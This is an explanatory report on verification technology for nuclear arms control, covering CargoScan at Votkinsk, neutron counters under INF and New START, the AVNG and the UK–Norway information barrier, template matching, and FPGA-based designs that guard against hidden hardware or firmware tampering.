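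On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides moved it into a building at the gate and guarded it together while their governments talked. On 9 March the factory announced that the railcar would leave. The American commander declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked to see inside the missile's canister. The Soviet side opened it, and Lifflander and his colleagues saw the three stages of what appeared to be an SS-25, rather than the two stages of an SS-20. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection but without a scan.

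Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles. The United States classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation, according to Lifflander.

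The objections in these accounts concerned what the machine recorded, what it did to the missile and who controlled its use, not a hidden function in a chip. The experts could therefore settle them by changing procedures. UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that the consultative bodies set up under American–Soviet treaties resolved many technical problems in this way. It added that the process works best when both parties want to avoid a political dispute.

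At the matching American factory in Magna, Utah, the memorandum let Soviet inspectors look at the missile stages and measure them directly instead of using an X-ray machine. Either side could end this arrangement, and the Soviet Union could then install its own imaging equipment.

### Neutron counters

Plutonium continually emits neutrons. In a common type of neutron counter, a tube of helium-3 gas absorbs some of them and produces an electrical pulse for each one. The counter gives only the total number of pulses, which reveals much less about a warhead than a full record of its radiation would.

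The INF Treaty's inspectors used neutron counters to distinguish the SS-25, which had one warhead, from the SS-20, which had three. Under the 1989 memorandum, the Americans chose two missiles of each type from nine that the Soviet side presented. Soviet staff measured neutrons at 57 or more points beneath each canister and at 16 points around it, while the Americans watched. The inspectors then picked one canister of each type and looked inside to confirm that the measurements came from the right missile.

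On later visits, inspectors took readings at up to 14 points and compared them with the earlier SS-25 readings. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the earlier one, they accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors also chose one canister at each site to be opened regardless of its readings, so a rigged counter could not guarantee that a banned missile would stay hidden.

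The memorandum also addressed who had last had private access to the counters. The Americans had to bring three, and the Soviet Union chose one to buy. It then had 30 days, with that counter in its possession, to decide whether to allow the design. If the Americans had put a transmitter in only one counter, the Soviet side had a one-in-three chance of choosing it, rising to certainty if all three had transmitters.

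Soviet staff could also partly dismantle the other two counters, but only with the Americans present and without damaging the counters. The Americans could then retest the counters. Between inspections the counters stayed in containers with American locks and seals, inside a store that neither side could open alone. Arriving inspectors had up to four hours to check the containers and counters. If someone had tampered with all the containers, the inspectors could use a new counter after the Soviet side had examined it.

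Inspectors kept using neutron counters under the later treaties on long-range weapons, START (1994–2009) and New START (2011–2026). Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, explain that New START allowed only simple neutron counts, from helium-3 detectors connected to commercial counters. Inspectors used them mainly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material. If the host says that an object is not a warhead, the count beside it should be close to the natural background. With a background of 100 counts, chance variation is typically about 10, so a count of 200 would be a clear warning. A low count is weaker evidence, because shielding can absorb neutrons and uranium emits far fewer than plutonium.

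If the inspecting country supplied the equipment, it had to send copies of that equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host then had eight hours to examine the equipment and could partly take it apart while inspectors were present. Between uses, the equipment stayed in a facility that the host controlled, where tampering would have been easier.

The inspectors' own checks were mostly functional tests. They placed a calibration source, a small radioactive object that emits neutrons, near the detector and confirmed that the count rose. Vavrek and colleagues report little or no testing for software tampering in the counter's microcontroller, the small programmable chip that runs it. A calibration source would expose a dead detector or one that always counted too low, but not a hidden switch that changed the count only when triggered.

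In a simple counter, though, such a switch must somehow distinguish a test from an inspection. Neutron pulses from a calibration source look much like those from plutonium, so the switch would have to rely on another cue, such as the time, the order of button presses or an outside signal, and simpler devices have fewer of these cues.

Vavrek and colleagues propose a stricter version of the functional test for future, more complex equipment. Before handing over the device, the inspector runs it with a secret sequence of random settings, including random clock times, and records the results. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two sets. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. For each pair of gamma-ray measurements, the test calculates

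(1/*J*) Σ (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′)

where *p* and *p*′ are the counts in the same energy channel before and after, and *J* is the number of channels, 1,024 in their experiment. A result near 1 is what chance alone would produce, and a much larger one suggests tampering.

One attack that Vavrek and colleagues tested would help a host hide the removal of a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. During the hour of the inspection, the altered software randomly duplicated about 10 per cent of the recorded gamma rays to make up for the missing material. They report that their method can detect this attack and a second one on the same software. It can catch a timed attack only if one of the random clock times falls within the attack period, so the inspector would have to choose many clock times around the planned inspection.

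New START is no longer a working example. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Why both sides could accept them

Each device answered a narrow question that the parties could write down in advance, such as whether a missile stage was longer than the permitted one. Most of the host's secrets also never entered the electronics. The inspectors had to set CargoScan's detectors to avoid imaging the middle of the missile, and an object that is not a warhead has no warhead design to reveal. The host could check these limits with a shield or a radiation detector, without understanding the inspector's software.

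The inspector could check these devices' readings against something it already knew or could find out, such as an earthquake, a calibration source or the inside of a canister. Much less of this checking is possible with devices that measure warheads directly, because the measurement itself is secret and the inspector may not open the warhead to compare.

These cases also qualify Cankaya's claim that attempts at mutually trusted electronics failed for anything beyond extremely minimal chips. Host states let treaty inspectors use commercial computers at Votkinsk and programmable microcontrollers under New START. However, the Soviet side did not rely on the computers at Votkinsk to hide the missile's design, and it objected to the machine storing data on tape. The New START counter comes closer to a shared processor, since the inspector used it after the host had examined and stored it. The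 parties accepted it without thoroughly authenticating its software, for a measurement meant mainly to show that nothing nuclear was there.

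## Two joint projects to measure warheads: the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative

Under New START, inspectors counted neutrons mostly to show that an object was not a warhead. A treaty that limits warheads themselves, or permanently removes their plutonium from military use, needs proof that a sealed container holds what the host has declared. Otherwise, the host could hand over scrap and keep the weapon. But the host will not let anyone open the container, and an instrument that can identify the contents from outside also collects data about the weapon's design.

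### What a warhead's radiation reveals

Plutonium emits gamma rays at particular energies, and each of its isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights) has its own set. A high-resolution detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum with a peak at each one. The heights of the peaks show the mix of isotopes, but they also depend on what the rays passed through on the way out. Suppose that an isotope emits two gamma rays in a known ratio *R*₀, and that a layer of thickness *t* absorbs one of them more strongly than the other. The detector then measures the ratio

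*R* = *R*₀ e^(−(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)*t*)

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ describe how strongly the layer absorbs each ray. An expert who can guess the material can look up both numbers and calculate the thickness:

*t* = ln(*R*₀/*R*) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

A real weapon has several layers, and its plutonium absorbs some of its own radiation, so the calculation would be harder. But a full spectrum has many peaks to work with.

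In an attribute measurement, the inspector sees the answers to a few yes-or-no questions agreed with the host beforehand, while an information barrier hides everything else, including the spectrum. Typical questions are whether the object contains plutonium, whether the mass is above a threshold, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which indicates weapon-grade material.

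Measuring the plutonium's mass requires two detectors. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in such groups, and a computer uses this to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. The computer then calculates the total plutonium mass from that estimate and the isotope ratio measured by the gamma-ray detector. For example, 90 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 implies 1,500 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of about 1.6 kilograms. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, the light would be red because the total is too low.

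The parties also have to fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, an inspector could ask whether the mass was above 5 kilograms, then above 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten such answers would narrow a range of 10 kilograms to about 10 grams.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a way to apply this kind of measurement to plutonium from dismantled weapons. The Russian minister Viktor Mikhailov, the American energy secretary Hazel O'Leary and the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, founded the initiative (*Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997). They wanted to examine the technical, legal and financial issues of letting the IAEA verify material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes (Shea, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, 2001). The agency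 would then monitor the material indefinitely, and neither country could take it back for weapons (Shea, *The Trilateral Initiative*).

The IAEA's usual methods did not suit this task. Its inspectors normally learn the amount and composition of the material in a container, and Russia classified both for its weapon plutonium. The IAEA also employs inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, so a leak could have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire such weapons.

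The three parties held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary for an IAEA symposium. At one of them, a workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999, American experts showed a first prototype that tested for the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio and its mass. The prototype combined different solutions to stimulate discussion, according to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012). A desktop computer running Windows and the IAEA's standard software processed the neutron data, while a much smaller computer with minimal software analysed the gamma-ray data. The United States did not certify the prototype for use on secret objects, and nobody authenticated it.

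### A weapon component at Los Alamos

The larger demonstration at Los Alamos, on 14–17 August 2000, was part of a separate American–Russian programme. The US Department of Defense was helping Russia build a storage facility at Mayak for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, a Los Alamos paper, mentions the Trilateral Initiative only as one of several possible uses for the equipment.

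At Mayak, Russia would have been the host. At Los Alamos the Americans took that role and measured one of their own weapon components in front of Russian officials. The component was a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The machine tested six attributes:

- the presence of plutonium
- a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1
- a mass above 500 grams
- the plutonium's age, with 1 January 1997 as the dividing line between old and new
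- the absence of plutonium oxide, since the Americans had declared that the object was not oxide
- symmetry, with no bank of neutron detectors deviating by more than 15 per cent from the average

The American government had already disclosed that every American pit containing plutonium holds at least 500 grams of it, so a green light for mass revealed nothing new.

White describes two gamma-ray detectors and a neutron counter, connected to small computers with Intel processors. Their software was small enough to fit on a floppy disk and ran from read-only memory. A mechanical iris in front of each gamma-ray detector kept the count rate the same for strong and weak sources, which prevented the counting-time leak that Tolk warned about. If anyone opened the shielded enclosure, a security circuit cut the power, which erased the measurements.

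The Americans first ran the machine on two unclassified samples in an open mode that showed the full data. One was an uneven stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 to be weapon-grade, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to the secure mode, which showed only the lights, and measured the pit. Finally, the Russians chose the oxide sample for another run in secure mode, to see whether it produced the same lights as before.

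The demonstration showed that a host could certify such a machine for a real weapon component, but it was much more limited as an exercise in authentication. One of its stated aims was to convince the Russians that an inspector would be able to authenticate the system fully. According to White, the Americans documented it as if Russia were going to do so. The visitors could look closely at the equipment and question the experts, but this is far less than examining it privately in their own laboratory.

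### A Russian machine with American money

The Trilateral Initiative's technical experts had meanwhile drawn up provisional requirements for their own machine, the AVNG, an attribute verification system that used neutrons and gamma rays. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built it, and the United States paid. Smith and MacArthur write in *AVNG* (2019) that the IAEA took part in the initial design. The parties signed the contract in Vienna on 30 November 2001, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues.

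The AVNG tested three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms and an isotope ratio below 0.1. American designs had put the electronics in shielded boxes, but VNIIEF built a shielded room around the detectors and computers and left only the operator's panel outside. Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG*, describe the parts:

- **Gamma-ray detector:** a germanium detector from the American company ORTEC.
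- **Neutron detector:** 164 tubes of helium-3, each a metre long, around a chamber big enough for a plutonium container. The amplifiers used a commercial chip from Amptek.
- **Control electronics:** ready-made industrial modules, each with a single defined function. An earlier version built from individual components had proved unreliable, because more than a hundred signal lines ran to the computers.
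- **Computers:** one microcomputer for measurement and another for control. White notes that the AVNG ran on eCos, a simple open-source operating system.
- **Operator's panel:** three pairs of red and green lamps, which fibre-optic cables connected to the rest of the machine.

The machine stored no measurements in permanent memory and cleared its working memory after every run. The designers kept the software, including the operating system, small enough for the Russian certification authorities to test exhaustively. Russia certified the machine for use at Sarov.

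The Americans examined the AVNG mainly through documents and meetings. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010), an American participant's account, describes two face-to-face meetings a year in the early stages, monthly conference calls and free exchange of emails. The American team discussed the design and the purchase of parts and saw the test results, so it knew what each module was supposed to do. But a data sheet cannot show that a module does nothing else, and the host had assembled the machine on its own premises.

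### Guarding against a hidden switch

Like the American machine, the AVNG had two modes. In the classified mode, observers would see only the lamps. In the unclassified mode, a monitor also showed the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron data and the calculated values, so that observers could check whether the lamps matched. The machine allowed this mode only if optical sensors detected two grooves on the container, which marked its contents as unclassified.

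Correct results in the open mode mean little if the machine can behave differently in the classified one. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain how the designers tried to rule this out. Only the control computer received signals about the type of container, and it could receive data from the measurement computer but not send any back. Software on the measurement computer would therefore get no signal that distinguished a test object from a secret one.

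This arrangement makes a hidden switch harder to build, but not impossible. A switch in the control computer could read both the mode and the data from the measurement computer. Software on the measurement computer might also recognise a test object by its radiation. The test sources contained plutonium oxide, whereas weapon components normally contain plutonium metal. Oxygen in the oxide causes extra neutrons, and the Los Alamos machine used them to distinguish oxide from metal. No American participant reported signs of tampering, but tests on oxide sources alone could not have exposed a switch of this kind.

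### Three days at Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009. The American observers never entered the secure area where it stood. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone line to the operators. Each morning a camera recorded the measurements, and each afternoon the Americans watched the video with Russian experts.

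The observers needed some assurance that the video was not an old recording. They gave the Russians objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's video. They telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose one of the plutonium sources to be measured, and asked for a calibration run with an empty container in place of the calibration source. The machine correctly rejected the empty container.

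Russia had made four plutonium sources for these tests. The table shows the three in Kondratov and colleagues' account of the measurements, with the lights each should have produced.

| Source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red | Days 1 and 2 |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green | Day 1 |
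| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red | Days 2 and 3 |

Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement produced the correct lights. The machine also gave the correct result for an "imitator" that contained no plutonium but emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. The fourth plutonium source had a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds. It would have been the hardest test of the machine's precision, but their account includes no run with it.

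On the third day, the operators used the open mode to measure the source with a ratio of 0.25. They then filled in a groove on its container, removed the monitor, armed the alarms and measured it again as if it were secret. This was the demonstration's most direct check that the machine gave the same result in both modes, but it involved only one source and the same plutonium oxide as before. Unlike the Americans at Los Alamos, the Russians did not measure a real weapon component.

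The operators also opened the door to the electronics during a classified run, opened the neutron detector during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the machine shut down as designed. These tests mattered mostly to the host because they showed that an accident or a break-in would not expose stored measurements.

The inspector's confidence depended on a chain of Russian evidence. A Russian plant had made the plutonium sources, and a Russian institute had measured and sealed them. American experts checked the analysis of those measurements and later saw the seals on video. Thron and colleagues conclude that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence in such a system, and that the parties must combine many partial measures. Luke calls tests with known plutonium samples less than ideal and says that how far authentication should go is an open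 research question.

Even if the machine had reported its measurements accurately, it could not have shown that the material came from a warhead. The 3.5 kilograms of oxide turned all three lights green, although the material had never been a warhead. A host could pass the same test with plutonium from another source and keep its weapons. To rule this out, an inspector would have to measure more attributes, such as the six at Los Alamos, or follow each container from the moment a weapon enters the dismantling plant.

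### Britain and Norway design a barrier together

In 2007, while work on the AVNG continued, Britain and Norway began their own project, which Hoibraten (2011), in a presentation on it, calls the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. That June, Tolk had presented the American approach to authentication and certification to a Norwegian study group. The same month, the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, offered her country as a "disarmament laboratory", according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Her colleague Des Browne followed in February 2008 with an invitation to weapons laboratories in the other four nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT.

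Hoibraten argues that Norway should be involved because the NPT makes all its members responsible for disarmament. If only nuclear-armed states inspected one another, everyone else would have to trust their account of the result. But Norway's involvement also tightened the rules on what Britain could reveal. When two nuclear powers inspect each other, a leak harms the host, whereas if Britain had revealed warhead design to Norwegian inspectors, both countries could have broken the NPT.

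The partners started with the dismantlement of a single warhead, which they considered the easiest task. They invented a nuclear-armed country called Torland and a country without nuclear weapons called Luvania. Norway played Torland first, and Britain played Luvania. The British made a familiarisation visit to Norway in 2008 and monitored the dismantlement of a pretend weapon there in 2009. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Britain hosted a familiarisation visit as Torland.

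Because Norway played the nuclear power, each side experienced the other's worries. British experts, whose real job was to protect secrets, had to judge a declaration without seeing the evidence. Norwegian experts had to decide what visitors could safely see, using "managed access", in which the host controls where inspectors go and what they can look at. The 2009 exercise used a pretend weapon, so it could test the procedures but not whether a barrier would hide a real weapon's spectrum.

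Alongside the exercises, the two countries worked together on the hardware and software for an information barrier built from simple parts. They made authentication a design requirement and said they wanted to learn how to build and maintain joint confidence in the equipment. Work on the barrier continued from 2010 to 2015, according to their report to an NPT conference, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

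Simple parts make it easier to afford the many copies that random selection requires. Even so, the barrier is one of the eight prototypes that Kütt and Glaser listed in 2019, and they regarded none of the eight as widely accepted.

The partners also studied what makes inspectors confident. Starting in 2013, they ran six exercises with King's College London for students at universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In 2015 Britain and Norway joined the United States and Sweden in a successor partnership called the Quad, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

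### Why neither device entered a treaty

In 2000 the members of the NPT called on the three parties to "complete and implement" the Trilateral Initiative, and ministers were still reviewing its progress in Vienna on 18 September 2001, as IAEA (2001) announced. By the IAEA's General Conference in 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow had decided to close it, for reasons that had little to do with the AVNG's electronics. They declared it a success and left it to each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a report from a Vienna research centre, but neither state did so.

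The dates support this account. The parties signed the AVNG contract less than a year before the Initiative closed, and the machine was not finished until almost seven years after that. Nobody had yet tried to authenticate it, so the two governments could not have rejected it for failing that test. The legal work was further along. Shea and Rockwood (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the Initiative's model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one.

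It is unclear whether the AVNG would have satisfied an inspector. No inspector received a copy to dismantle, and no one used the machine on a secret object under treaty conditions. Some of those who call the closure a lost opportunity worked on the Initiative and naturally think well of what it achieved. In 2018, nine years after the Sarov demonstration, Benz and Tolk still described reassuring both sides at once as a challenge.

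The technical and political obstacles also reinforced each other. Luke considers it wasteful to develop advanced information barriers without a particular agreement in mind, because designers need to know which measurements the parties will make and how each could leak secrets. The AVNG team had this guidance at first, since the Initiative had fixed three attributes and assumed that all of them needed protection. After 2002, the team was building for an agreement that nobody was negotiating. Luke reports that the work took much too long and that many experts left during it, and attributes part of the delay to budgets and policymakers.

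Britain and Norway had no treaty in mind when they started. Norway has no warheads to dismantle, and no agreement obliged Britain to let foreign inspectors measure its own. The fact that no treaty uses their information barrier is therefore weak evidence against the design. The same is true of other verification designs now that New START has expired. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day workshop at which 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers practised negotiating warhead verification because they had no real negotiations to learn from.

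The Trilateral Initiative does not fit well with the claim in the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* that the United States and Russia could not agree on a trusted chip design. Experts from both countries agreed on the specifications of a machine with two computers, and one country built it with the other's money. The two governments then stopped before either had to decide whether to rely on the machine's green light.

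## American laboratory designs for electronics that both sides could check

The AVNG's lamps all turned green for 3.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide that had never been part of a weapon. American laboratories had also worked on a stricter test, template matching, which checks whether an object gives off the same radiation as a genuine warhead of the declared type. But the device must hold a secret record of a real warhead, which gives the host even more reason to worry about what else is inside it.

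### Comparing a warhead with a reference warhead

The parties first measure a reference object that both accept as genuine, and this measurement becomes the template. When the host later presents an object for dismantlement, the device measures it, compares the result with the template behind an information barrier, and shows only pass or fail.

The inspector does not need to know what the warhead contains, and the parties do not have to agree on attributes such as a minimum mass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes specific enough to describe real warheads may themselves be sensitive. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), attributes also have to be broad to protect classified information, which makes them easier to imitate.

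Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give a small example of the arithmetic. Their device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges, or bins, and stops after exactly 262,144 rays. At a typical rate of 2,000 a second, this takes a little over two minutes. The template consists of the 12 counts that a genuine object should produce. For each new object, the device calculates

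χ² = Σ (*N* − *T*)² / *T*

where *N* is the measured count in a bin, *T* is the template's count for the same bin, and the sum covers all 12 bins. If only chance separates the object from the template, the result averages about 11 and exceeds 30 about once in a thousand measurements. Suppose that the threshold is 30 and that a fake shifts 1,000 rays from a bin that should hold 40,000 to one that should hold 20,000. Those two bins alone add 25 + 50 = 75, so the fake fails. If it shifts only 200 rays, they add 3, which is easily mistaken for chance.

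Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time. This is evidence that the method accepts genuine objects, but not that it rejects fakes. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly in manufacture and age, so the parties might have to negotiate a higher threshold, which would let closer imitations through.

A passing result is also meaningful only if the template is genuine. If the host persuaded the inspector to accept a fake as the reference object, identical fakes would pass. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the inspector could choose the reference warhead, perhaps directly from the front of a ballistic missile, where the host has good reason to keep working weapons.

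The inspector then needs to know that nobody has replaced the template between inspections. The device can display the template's hash when the parties first accept the template, and the inspector can check for the same hash on every later visit. But the template has only 12 numbers, so an inspector might be able to work them out from the hash by guessing. An inspector who could narrow each one to ten possibilities would have at most a trillion combinations to try. Glaser and colleagues therefore add 208 bits that the host chooses. If the host picks them at random, the inspector has about 4 × 10^62 times as many combinations to try.

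### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET, short for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology, used a high-resolution gamma-ray detector. Such a detector is good at telling similar objects apart, but an expert could use its spectrum to work out the thickness of a warhead's layers. The design called for hardware simple enough for both parties to inspect completely and software that they would develop together, so that neither could add a feature without giving the other a chance to read it. The inspector would still have to confirm that the finished device ran the agreed program and nothing else.

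Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) collects less detail. Its sodium iodide detector blurs together gamma rays of similar energy, and the system then reduces the spectrum to total counts in 16 energy bins. An expert can learn much less from these totals than from a spectrum with sharp peaks, but the totals are still sensitive, so TRIS also needs an information barrier.

Sandia split the electronics into two parts. The "red" side receives the detector's data, calculates the 16 numbers and compares them with the stored template. It passes only the non-sensitive result to the "black" side, which communicates with the user. Vavrek and colleagues note that devices like TRIS also give the user few settings to adjust, because every setting is a possible way to manipulate the measurement.

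TRIS grew out of a system at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. Staff there have used that system since 1994 to confirm the identities of plutonium pits in closed containers. Sandia's researchers concluded that template matching could be robust without revealing classified information. The system's long use at Pantex is good evidence that the measurement is practical. But the Americans were checking their own stock with their own device, so no foreign inspector had to decide whether to believe the result, and nobody had to worry that a foreign supplier had hidden a transmitter in it.

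TRIS's template was also hard for an inspector to trust. According to Glaser and colleagues, TRIS stores the template electronically and signs it as a whole. An inspector can use the signature to check that nobody has changed the template, but can never see any part of it to judge whether it looks plausible.

Glaser and colleagues propose punching the template into a card instead, and demonstrate the idea on a device with a 1970s processor. The parties can cover the card with a mask that leaves some holes visible. One mask would show only that the counts in certain bins were below 4,096. Another would reveal the whole count in a bin where most of the gamma rays come from a known calibration source, so the inspector could check that it made sense. If the host later agreed to reveal more, the parties would only need a new mask.

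This makes the template easier to check, but the electronics that read and compare it still have to be checked too. Glaser and colleagues wrote that, as of 2020, nobody had authenticated any information barrier, mostly because inspectors had such difficulty trusting the hardware and software.

### Written rules for inspectable equipment

In 1999 an American working group set out what an information barrier had to do, and in 2000 another group took up authentication. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then gave engineers detailed advice on authentication in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*. They had the plutonium store at Mayak in mind.

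Russia would build two instruments for the store. A recording device would check every canister on arrival for plutonium with a weapon-grade isotope ratio. A larger machine would later test a sample of the stored canisters for mass and the absence of oxide as well. The Americans would have to rely on both instruments without seeing the spectra.

Because tests with known sources can miss a hidden switch, Geelhood and colleagues conclude that authentication requires complete openness about hardware and software, and that designers have to plan for it from the start. Their rules include:

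- **Circuit boards:** Designers should use printed boards rather than hand-wired ones, so that an examiner can trace every connection.
- **Spare functions:** They should leave out or disable everything the measurement does not need, such as unused ports and memory. A video card may be one unnecessary complication.
- **Operating systems:** They should use a minimal one or none at all, because inspectors generally cannot authenticate an operating system.
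- **Software:** The inspector should receive the source code with comments, the build instructions and a copy of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. A rigged compiler could insert a function that appears nowhere in the source code.
- **Modules:** They should use identical modules throughout the system, which leaves the inspector fewer designs to study.

Cost was one of the main arguments for these rules. The same limited budget had to cover designing, building and authenticating the equipment. Closed software might save a little money at first, but the inspector would then have to spend far more working out what it did. Geelhood and colleagues wrote that if the inspector could not establish that a machine was credible, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the canister.

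The AVNG, whose contract the parties signed four months later, fits several of these rules, with ready-made, single-function modules and a small open-source operating system. But tracing every line on a circuit board shows an examiner only how the chips are connected, not what is inside them. To check the chips themselves, the guidelines rely instead on comparing parts with their documentation, selecting modules at random and testing duplicates in private.

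### Both processes at once

The random selection that MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012 was part of a longer procedure meant to satisfy both parties, each of which wanted to be the last to have private access to the equipment. The inspector picks one copy to use and at least one to take home, and any others go into storage under joint seals as spares. The parties then test the chosen copy together at the host's site before using it for the inspection.

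At home, the inspector can run any test on the copy, even one that destroys it. MacArthur and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest question, whether the device exactly matches the documented design.

The joint test at the host's site is much harder to arrange. Ideally, the inspector would measure an object whose contents only the inspector knew, so that no one could rig the device to give the right answer. But the device measures kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which belong to the host and cannot leave its site. MacArthur and colleagues think the host could own test objects that the inspector trusts, though this would not be simple to arrange. They struggle to see how anyone could put one of these objects into the device without the host knowing which one it was.

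They also suggest a pulse generator that feeds artificial neutron and gamma-ray signals into the electronics. The inspector could switch the signals without moving any plutonium, but this would not test the detectors, and both sides would have one more device to check. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which on-site tests a host could allow.

The procedure therefore deals with the order in which each side handles the device, but it depends on an examination at home that can detect tampering.

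### Programmable logic instead of a processor

Later designers tried to make that examination easier by replacing the microprocessor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections the user sets by loading a file. An ordinary microprocessor has many functions that a radiation detector never uses, and an attacker could exploit any of them. The designer can limit an FPGA to the functions that the measurement needs.

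Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, built a template-matching prototype around the Red Pitaya, a commercial circuit board. The board combines an FPGA with fast converters that turn the detector's electrical pulses into numbers, so fewer separate parts lie between the detector and the finished spectrum. The prototype suggested that the parties might be able to use a common computing platform instead of designing all the electronics themselves.

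Sandia took a similar idea further. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes an FPGA-based barrier that would work with different sensors. Treaty partners could then develop one set of authentication and certification procedures for the hardware, instead of a new set for each instrument. They could also reuse parts of the programming, such as the part that processes the detector's pulses.

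Reusing the hardware saves work, but an intruder could also reprogram the device to give false readings, so the inspector has to check which configuration file is loaded before every use. The FPGA is also a complex commercial chip, and a trojan in its silicon would remain whichever file the parties loaded.

A year later the same group proposed a way to divide the supply of parts in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024). The host supplies the hardware on the red side, where the secret data are, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the programming loaded into that hardware. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result.

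The host made the red side, so it has no reason to fear that the inspector built a transmitter into it. The inspector knows that the host did not write a hidden switch into the firmware. Each party also receives the result on its own equipment, so the inspector does not depend on a lamp that the host wired.

Both sides would still face risks. The host's hardware could contain a trojan that detects the inspector's firmware and changes its result. The inspector's firmware could leak secrets through the permitted output, for example by showing "fail" whenever a secret number is odd. That would reveal only one bit per measurement, but the bits would add up over many inspections. The host would want to read the firmware before loading it, and the inspector would want proof that the host had loaded it unchanged. The split still gives each side a narrower question to investigate than whether an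 entire foreign device can be trusted.

### Inspecting a design in stages

Reading an FPGA's programming is difficult because engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, and software converts it into the file that the chip uses. The software first turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them, and then turns the netlist into the final file, called a bitfile. An inspector who sees only the bitfile has to work backwards from millions of bits.

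Brotz proposed in 2019 that both parties check the design after each stage. They first agree on requirements that list every permitted function, and anything not listed is forbidden. They then compare the engineers' description with the requirements, the netlist with the description, and the bitfile with the netlist. Whatever passes becomes the trusted reference for the next stage.

These are functional comparisons, in which the two things look different but should do the same job. Once the parties trust a bitfile, they can use an exact comparison before each inspection, checking that the loaded file matches the trusted copy bit for bit or has the same hash. This leaves little room for error, whereas a functional comparison usually leaves some doubt.

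Brotz suggests measuring that doubt by testing each comparison method on many designs, some unaltered and some deliberately altered. Testers would record the share of unaltered designs that the method accepts and the share of altered designs that it rejects. One organisation could make the changes and another could look for them without knowing where they were, much as Puschner's red and blue teams did with finished chips.

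Both kinds of error matter more when the checks form a chain. If each of the three comparisons wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest designs, about 14 per cent will fail at least one. A missed change is worse, because the altered version becomes the trusted reference. If the netlist check misses a hidden function, the bitfile will contain that function too and still match the netlist perfectly.

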